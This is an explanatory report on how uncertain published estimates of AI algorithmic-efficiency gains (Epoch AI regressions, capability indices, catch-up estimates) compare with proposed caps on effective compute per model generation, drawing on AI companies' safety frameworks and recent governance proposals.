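# How uncertain estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency compare with proposed caps on each model generation

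## Effective compute and the idea of capping each model generation

Effective compute measures the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for how well the training method uses that power. Two laboratories can use the same number of arithmetic operations and produce models of different quality because one has better algorithms. Effective compute counts the better algorithms as extra operations, so both models can be compared on one scale. AI companies adopted the measure in 2023 and 2024 to decide when a growing model needed new safety tests. It could also be the unit for a stricter rule, a per-generation cap, under which no new model could have more than, say, four times the effective compute of the one before it.

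A regulator enforcing a cap on effective compute could count the operations from hardware records. The contribution of algorithms can't be measured directly, so the regulator would have to estimate it, and the published estimates have wide error bars.

### From operations to effective compute

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of their values in pretraining. The model receives a very large body of text and code, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as code that passes its tests.

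Training compute, or physical compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would then take about 6 × 10^24 operations.

Pretraining loss, the usual score for the result, is the model's average error in predicting text that developers kept out of the training data. The error at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

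Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity, and a simple version is:

loss = L₀ + A / C^α

C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, each doubling of compute shrinks the part of the loss above L₀ by about 3.4%.

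Researchers estimate effective compute by reading this curve backwards, from loss to compute. They fit a scaling law to a reference algorithm, train the new model with the new method, and find the compute at which the reference curve reaches the new model's loss. If the new model took 10^25 operations and the old method would have needed 4 × 10^25 to do as well, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 relative to the old method, and the efficiency multiplier is 4.

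Because the curve is flat, small errors in loss cause large errors in the effective compute read from it. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the part of the loss above the floor shifts effective compute by about 22%, and a 5% error shifts it by a factor of 2.7. A laboratory can measure loss very precisely on one fixed set of text, but comparing models across different texts or fitting the floor L₀ is much harder.

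Companies have not settled on one definition either. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, describes a single metric that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. A footnote equates a sixfold increase in this metric with a roughly 2 to 2.5 times increase in model size. This fits the common practice of growing parameters and data in equal proportion, which would multiply each by the square root of 6, or about 2.4.

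Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the fullest definition of effective compute. It defines a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric. The choice of tasks matters for a cap because a new method that helps mainly with code would register as a larger increase on a code-heavy mix than on general text.

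### The two formulas

Outsiders usually cannot fit a laboratory's scaling curves. They work instead from the halving time, the period in which better algorithms halve the compute that a fixed level of performance requires. Two formulas then give the size of a step:

efficiency multiplier = 2^(months between models / halving time)

generation step = growth in training compute × efficiency multiplier

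In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a central estimate of eight months for the halving time in language model pretraining. At that rate, a model trained a year after its predecessor with the same training compute would have about 2.8 times the effective compute (2^1.5, because twelve months contain one and a half halvings). If the laboratory also doubled its training compute, the increase would be about 5.7 times.

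A fourfold cap would forbid that model. To stay within the limit, the laboratory could raise its training compute by a factor of only about 1.4. If it waited two years between models, better algorithms alone would raise effective compute by a factor of 8, so it would have to train with less compute than before or leave some of those algorithms unused.

Growth in compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, so a faster pace of progress compounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in a footnote, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, producing a ninefold "effective scaleup." Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, producing a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

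Both formulas are simplifications. The first assumes that progress is steady and that a laboratory's methods improve at the same pace as the field's. It also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, although the savings from many innovations depend on scale. A halving time estimated from pretraining, such as Epoch AI's, leaves out any gains from post-training.

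### The average rate and the single step

Epoch AI's estimate of eight months has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In the first formula, that range gives a one-year multiplier between 1.8 and 5.3. The interval is for the average pace of a whole field, and more and better data would narrow it.

A cap applies to one model from one laboratory, so the relevant range is a prediction interval, which covers uncertainty about both the field's average rate of progress and how far a single step may deviate from it. These deviations can be large because progress is uneven. Epoch AI credits the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with almost two years' worth of algorithmic progress. At an eight-month halving time, that is nearly an eightfold gain in efficiency. A laboratory that adopted the transformer between one model and the next would have improved far more than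 the average, and one that missed it would have improved much less.

Statisticians combine the two doubts on a logarithmic scale, where multiplications become additions. If both are independent and roughly bell-shaped:

(spread of one step)² = (uncertainty of the average)² + (scatter of steps around the average)²

In an invented example, the estimated average gain is 1.5 doublings a year, or 2.8 times, with a standard error of 0.3 doublings, and individual laboratories vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then 1.9 to 4.3 times, while the 95% prediction interval for one laboratory's gain in a year is 1.1 to 7.0 times. Knowing the average exactly would narrow the prediction interval only slightly, to about 1.3 to 6.4 times, because laboratories would still vary.

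Published studies mostly report the first kind of interval. Anyone who used it to judge whether a given model complied with a cap would be too confident, by an amount that depends on how much laboratories differ.

### Where "a few times" comes from

The idea that a few-fold increase in effective compute is a meaningful step goes back to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies began publishing in 2023. These are voluntary policies for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Tests for dangerous abilities take weeks, and a model can gain abilities during training, so the companies needed a rule for how much effective compute could grow between rounds of tests.

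OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest interval. OpenAI committed to running its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The document does not define effective compute. Anthropic chose a fourfold interval in 2023 and kept it in the 2024 version, while Google aimed for a sixfold interval.

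| Framework | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Other trigger | Buffer below the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | major algorithmic breakthrough | no figure |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | every 3 months | 6 times |
| Google, May 2024 | 6 times | every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains | headroom, no figure |

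All of these numbers were triggers for tests, not caps. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a laboratory could scale a model up sixteenfold in one training run if it stopped to test at four times and again at sixteen. A bad test result combined with missing safeguards could halt the run, but the size of the increase alone could not.

The calendar triggers account for gains that effective compute does not capture. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it counted improvements from fine-tuning in months because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. A cap in effective compute would also miss these gains, and this omission has grown as laboratories have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

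Anthropic's 2023 buffer is an early example of a safety margin measured in effective compute. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model passes one round of tests just below that point, and the next round comes after another fourfold increase, at about two thirds of the dangerous level. The model is then still below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5, which leaves time to finish the tests while training continues.

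That factor of 1.5 also had to cover any measurement error. If Anthropic had measured a sixfold increase between tests as fourfold, it would have had no margin left. For comparison, halving times of five and eight months, both within Epoch AI's interval, give one-year multipliers that differ by a factor of nearly 1.9. Anthropic could use its own loss curves instead of published halving times, so its error was probably smaller than that of a regulator or other outsider without those curves. Google had even less room. Its test interval and buffer were both sixfold, so it had a margin only if its tests triggered early.

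In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict capabilities that far ahead with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic dropped the figure from its 2024 policy because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise one.

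Two provisions in that 2024 policy came close to a cap. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed a higher standard of security that Anthropic could not yet meet, the company would train nothing of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute" relative to that model. This second provision was a strict ceiling on effective compute, but both provisions were temporary and depended on test results.

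Anthropic has since removed the fixed multiple that served as a trigger in its policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

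The other two companies have also revised their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability that could cause severe harm. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) requires tests of how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could pose heightened risk without extra safeguards.

### Calls to limit growth

Proposals to limit growth itself date from the same period as the test triggers. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. In May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever went further in *Governance of superintelligence* and suggested a collective agreement, backed by an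 international body, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Neither text included a figure.

Of the two suggestions, a limit on physical compute is easy to check but ignores algorithms, while a limit on capability includes algorithms but faces the full difficulty of measuring them. A limit on each generation also differs from a yearly rate. A laboratory under a fourfold per-generation cap could train two successive models in a year and advance sixteenfold, unless the rule set a minimum time between models or defined a generation in a way that prevented this.

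Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that keeping humans in control requires limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity as the shared measure, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

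The proposal names no number and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the text as it stands, since a limit with no starting value cannot constrain anyone. The demand for proof of safeguards could still be binding if someone had the authority to reject the proof. OpenAI's thresholds concern how far AI may rise above human ability, so they would restrict the size of a generation step only indirectly, by placing checkpoints along the way.

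Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants a law on frontier AI and outlined five principles for it in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of them concern risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two, which bear directly on growth, are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

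Caps on each model generation are only proposals, and no laboratory or legislature has yet written them into rules, so any figure for a cap is hypothetical. Based on the old test triggers, 2, 4 and 6 times are reasonable values to examine. A cap of 10 times adds a looser case, just above the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example year.

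## Estimates from the published record of language models

The eight-month halving time that Epoch AI published in 2024 comes from a regression, a statistical fit to the results of models that others had already trained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same loss. The March 2024 preprint and the revision for NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, give similar central estimates but quite different error bars.

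The researchers gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and tested 25 themselves. The scores came from three standard collections of test text: Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. For each model they needed the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. Many papers left out at least one of these, which reduced the sample to 231 models. In the main analysis they used at most three models from any one paper, so that a single team's near-identical models would not count as independent evidence.

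### From a scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which treats model size and data separately:

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. To bring in algorithms, the researchers assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow at constant rates:

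effective parameters = N × e^(a·t)

effective data = D × e^(b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. When effective parameters and effective data replace N and D in the scaling law, loss falls as model size, data and t increase.

Effective data doubles when e^(b·t) equals 2, which takes ln 2 / b years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the halving time for compute is:

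halving time = ln 2 / (a + b)

The regression gives a and b indirectly, as the yearly shrinkage of each error term divided by that term's exponent. It estimates the exponents α and β by comparing models of different sizes, and the yearly shrinkage by comparing models of different dates. In the preprint, the data term shrinks by 0.036 a year and has an exponent of 0.040, so b is 0.9. The parameter term shrinks by 0.004 a year and has an exponent of 0.068, so a is about 0.06. Together they give a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report.

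On these figures, almost all progress came from better use of data, but that split is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. When one estimate is high, the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The method also cannot distinguish cleverer use of data from cleaner data.

The result is sensitive to the exponents because they are small and the calculation divides by each one. The 95% interval for the data exponent runs from 0.023 to 0.062. If the other coefficients stayed fixed, those two values would give halving times of about 5 and 13 months.

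The researchers calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula to each. A 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results, so each end depends on two or three extreme fits.

### How the interval widened between versions

| Version | Basis | Central estimate (months) | Interval (months) | Confidence level |
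|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred specification | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 95% |
| Preprint | ten best specifications, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 95% |
| Preprint | headline | about 8 | 5 to 14 | 95% |
| NeurIPS | preferred specification | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 90% |
| NeurIPS | preferred specification | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 95% |
| NeurIPS | different formulas, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% |
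| NeurIPS | different formulas, pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 95% |
| NeurIPS | headline | about 8 | 2 to 22 | 90% |

The preprint's headline range of 5 to 14 months is the rounded interval for its preferred specification, which is one formula with one set of fitting choices. It shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of models if that formula were correct. The NeurIPS headline range of 2 to 22 months pools many formulas, so it also includes uncertainty about which formula to use. The preprint already contained a pooled interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, but did not use it as the headline range.

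Ho and colleagues explain the change in an appendix to the NeurIPS version. They rechecked their data, fixed errors, and changed which specifications they pooled. The preprint had combined the ten best-scoring specifications, several of which could be the same formula fitted with slightly different settings. The NeurIPS version uses each formula once, with its best setting. By the scores printed in that version, the old method's ten specifications would come from only four formulas, while the new pool draws on about a dozen.

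The wider headline range also has the lower confidence level. A 90% interval leaves out twice as many outcomes as a 95% interval, so from the same results it would be narrower. Anyone who compares "5 to 14" with "2 to 22" directly will therefore underestimate how much the stated uncertainty grew. At 95%, the pooled range is 0.9 to 24.6 months. (One passage in the NeurIPS version labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95%, but the abstract and two appendices show that it is the 90% interval.)

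The preferred specification's estimate also fell, from 8.4 to 6.1 months. New pooling cannot affect a single specification, so the corrected data are the most likely cause. Ho and colleagues note that the new estimate lies well inside the original interval, but it raises the implied gain from one year of progress from 2.7 to 3.9 times. Under a fourfold cap, the higher gain would leave almost no room for extra compute, while the lower one would leave some.

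The pooled range better reflects the uncertainty a regulator faces, since nobody knows which formula is right. But its fast end, a halving time of 1.7 months, is hard to believe. It would mean an efficiency gain of more than 130 times a year, and Ho and colleagues see reason to be sceptical of such values. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives only the narrower range.

### Why the data allow so many answers

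Over the period of the study, researchers improved their algorithms while the physical compute used for training doubled about every six months. A typical later model therefore had both better algorithms and a much larger training run than an earlier one, which makes it hard to estimate by regression how much of the improvement came from each. The most informative models are the exceptions, such as a small model published late or an unusually large one published early.

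None of the intervals account for bias from laboratories' choices about how much data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assumes every laboratory is equally efficient in a given year, so Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI. In practice, laboratories differ, and they decide how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes part of the gain to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

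The second case may be the real one. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the data exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues find about 0.04. Because the exponent is the denominator, Whitfill's first rough calculation is that the study overstates progress about ninefold. If that were right, a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues offer one. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. The ninefold figure is too rough to use as a correction, but it shows that the bias could be larger than the whole published interval. Bootstrapping can't detect such a bias because every resample contains it.

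The choice of formula also matters. Ho and colleagues tried 15 formulas with six settings each, about 90 specifications in all. Some let algorithms improve only the use of parameters or only the use of data. Others gave transformers their own exponents or let the exponents change over time. The researchers compared the specifications by cross-validation, leaving out each language model in turn, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing result. The preferred specification explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and formulas with different scaling exponents typically explained 88 to 91%. Formulas with different accounts of progress therefore fit the record almost equally well. In the preprint, another specification scored very slightly better than the preferred one. Ho and colleagues did not choose it because it had two more coefficients and gave a separate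 rate of progress for each set of test text.

Some developers train on the same text many times, so the researchers also had to decide how to count training data. Their main analysis counts each text once. When they counted every repetition and dropped the models whose number of repetitions they didn't know, the preprint's central estimate fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass through the data, the estimate rose to 9.1 months, so much of the difference came from which models were in the sample.

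Perplexity scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can use whole words or pieces of words, and switching from whole words to pieces can lower an older model's perplexity by about 30% with no other change. Undoing the odd formatting of one Wikipedia test set lowered perplexity by about 10%. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress also lowers perplexity by around 10%, so one change of tokenizer can look like more than three years of progress.

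They argue that most such differences act as noise, and that average testing practice cannot have shifted by anything like 10% every year. Their check on vocabulary size supports this, since adding a term for it barely moved the preprint's estimate, to 8.0 months, although the interval widened to between 4.0 and 17.1 months. Growth in the length of text that a model can take into account is harder to dismiss. By their rough calculation, it could have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether to count it as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition.

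Data are also sparse before 2017, which makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and colleagues tested this by allowing a different rate before and after a chosen year. The two rates differed markedly when the split was at 2017, but mostly did not when it was at other years between 2016 and 2020. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and said their method lacked the statistical power to detect a smaller one. The formula assumes a constant rate, which the data are too sparse to test well.

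### An estimate that fails

The weakness of the data is clearest in a footnote. To estimate how fast algorithms improved apart from the transformer, Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the 127 models without transformers, most of them recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token after another. The preprint's central estimate for these models was 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for the full sample, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

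A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. At −30.6 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss would double every two and a half years. The interval also includes zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress. No progress would mean an infinite halving time, which lies beyond both ends of the range. The estimate therefore rules out almost nothing, and its central value could match the main result by chance. In the NeurIPS version, the 90% interval for this group is −11.7 to 8.0 months, which Ho and colleagues call extremely noisy.

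The range is strange because the halving time is ln 2 divided by the rate of progress. As the estimated rate falls toward zero, the halving time grows without limit, and a negative rate gives a negative halving time. A regulator would do better to ask for an interval on the yearly rate, because zero progress is an ordinary value near the middle of that scale.

### One innovation larger than a cap

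Ho and colleagues also estimated how much the transformer alone improved efficiency. They added to the formula a factor that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage, then calculated how much extra compute an older architecture would need to reach the same loss. They call the result a compute-equivalent gain, the efficiency multiplier for a single innovation.

In the preprint, the transformer lowers loss by 4.6%, and the compute-equivalent gain is 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Together, the loss reduction and the gain imply a scaling exponent of about 0.024, so the fitted curve is even flatter than the earlier example, which had an exponent of 0.05. In the NeurIPS version, the gain is 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

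Under the preprint's central estimate, a laboratory that switched to the transformer between two models without adding compute would have exceeded a cap of 2, 4 or 6 times. At the lower end of the interval, it would have complied with a fourfold cap, and at the upper end it would have exceeded a tenfold cap by a factor of more than four. A regulator could not have determined from this regression whether the laboratory had complied with either cap.

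The gain also depends on the test. Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of the test passages, and transformers have a larger advantage on long texts. They mention an earlier comparison in which a 2017 transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system on English-to-French translation.

The gain from even a well-understood innovation can be hard to estimate. The Chinchilla scaling law was itself an advance, because it led developers to use more data for a given model size. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues calculated that it saved a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. The same calculation in the NeurIPS version gives 1.25 and 1.6. At PaLM's scale, the preprint's figure would have used up a fourfold cap, while the revised figure would have left most of it.

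### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

If compute requirements halved about every seven and a half months from 2014 to 2023, they would have fallen by a factor of around 22,000. Ho and colleagues published this figure as a naive extrapolation. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion times.

Compounding over nine years magnifies any error in the rate. The same extrapolation gives a gain of about 190 times at one end of the preprint's preferred interval (14.3 months) and about 17 million times at the other (4.5 months).

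Nobody has directly observed a gain of 22,000 times, and the dataset contains no gain of even 10,000 times. To observe one, researchers would need an old model that used 22,000 times as much compute as a new model with the same loss. Hardly anyone in 2014 could have trained a model that large with the methods of the day. Researchers could instead train a tiny model with modern methods to match an ordinary model from 2014, but many modern methods may do little at that size. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that developers could now train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

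The extrapolation also ignores that efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that experiments and earlier literature account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. It attributes most of the remaining gain to innovations that save more compute in larger training runs.

Models can be compared directly over shorter periods. Ho and colleagues picked well-known models and looked for later ones that reached a similar loss with less compute. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months with Nvidia's Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 months with GPT-2 and 6.9 months with DeepMind's Gopher. In the revised version, they reported 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for another model, ALiBi. These figures support the general size of the main estimate, but the choice of reference model alone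 can change the result by a factor of 2.5. That would matter for a rule that measures each generation against the one before it.

### The same method applied to images

The approach came from an earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which analysed models that sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted accuracy to compute, data and the year, and estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

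An older method had given a slower rate. Researchers at OpenAI measured how much compute newer designs needed to match the accuracy of the 2012 model AlexNet, and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such results depend heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. In their model, the halving time was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% but only 0.7 months for 88%. Early designs might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach the higher level, so the method attributes nearly all of the improvement to algorithms. A per-generation cap would face the same difficulty, because a laboratory's newest model may perform at a level that its older methods could hardly reach at any scale.

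Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset was so small that very different sets of coefficients fitted it almost equally well. In 2 to 5% of the bootstrap samples, the fit switched to one of these alternatives, which greatly increased the standard errors. They assumed constant progress because they had too few models per year to estimate anything more detailed, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant.

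The agreement between the two fields' halving times, eight and nine months, is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both and used much the same method. Any bias that comes from laboratories choosing their own compute could affect both results. The interval of 4 to 25 months is also so wide that most plausible estimates for language would have fallen inside it.

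### The field's past and one laboratory's next model

Both studies describe past progress. The vision study appeared in December 2022, and the language data end in 2023. Ho and colleagues say future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or faster if investment grows. Neither regression covers gains from post-training.

Most of the language models were also small. Ho and colleagues took 10^25 operations as the size of a frontier training run in 2024, which is about a thousand times the top of the range containing most of their data. Applying their rate to frontier models assumes that the savings carry over to that scale.

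A cap would apply to one laboratory over a short period, where the regressions are least reliable. Ho and colleagues designed their formula for periods of several years and say that it is not reliable for shorter periods or specific innovations. Neither study estimates how much laboratories differ from the average, since both assume the same rate of progress for every developer. Even the range of 2 to 22 months is therefore a confidence interval, not the prediction interval that a cap would require.

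Anson Ho, first author of the language study, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that almost all the evidence points to compute requirements falling severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. He called the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because they rest on limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions.

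## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

The regressions on published models end in 2023 and measure models only by how well they predict text. Later estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, such as science exams or bugs to fix in real software. Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator cares about, and they reflect at least some of the gains from post-training. But a single benchmark is rarely useful for long, because early models score near zero and within a year or two new models get almost everything right. To follow progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into one capability index.

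### How a capability index works

The method resembles item response theory, which statisticians use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models with this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

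A computer estimates C, D and α together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model gets a high capability if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty if capable models do badly on it. Researchers can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests, for example by taking both. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

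The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Some of its errors reflected specialisation, which a single number per model can't show. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

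Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from 41 benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

### From a score to an efficiency multiplier

The index itself contains no information about compute. Ho and colleagues added it in a second step, by assuming that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

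C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability that a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same C. If b rises by Δb in a year, then:

efficiency multiplier for one year = e^(Δb / k)

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier of capability. They left out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, or a halving time of just under five months.

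The stated range is 1 to 50 times a year. Most of that width comes from k, as the results for each family show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly multiplier, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly multiplier, most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |

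The last column uses the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability. Its central estimate is 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to exclude them. The interval in each row covers only the uncertainty about the trend in b. It treats k as known, although each k comes from only four models.

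In the same data, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year from compute and algorithms together (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At the average k, that is a 26-fold increase in effective compute each year. A fourfold increase corresponds to 0.23 units, which the best models gained in about five months. A laboratory that kept pace with them and released one new generation a year would have exceeded a fourfold cap with every generation.

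### Catching up and moving ahead

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster progress. Aaron Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several capability levels, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the falling compute requirement.

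The slopes of the lines varied widely, with a median gain of 16-fold a year. When Scher weighted the levels by judgement, the mean was about 60-fold a year, which is a halving time of two months. Scher forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Many of the lines rest on a handful of models, so one odd pair can dominate the estimate. Epoch AI notes that the line for one capability level gives a gain of 30,000 times a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or 244 million times, over a year. The median, 16 times a year, is a safer summary than the mean because it resists such outliers better. According to the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, three capability levels without some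 of the doubtful models still gave gains of 16 to 26 times a year. However, developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

All of these figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that a developer can reach with a given large amount of compute. Catching up is easier, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from and took 3% of the compute used to train that model. Whoever trains the small model saves compute, but the 3% doesn't include the compute spent on the larger one. Distillation also doesn't help a developer who already has the best model to build a better one.

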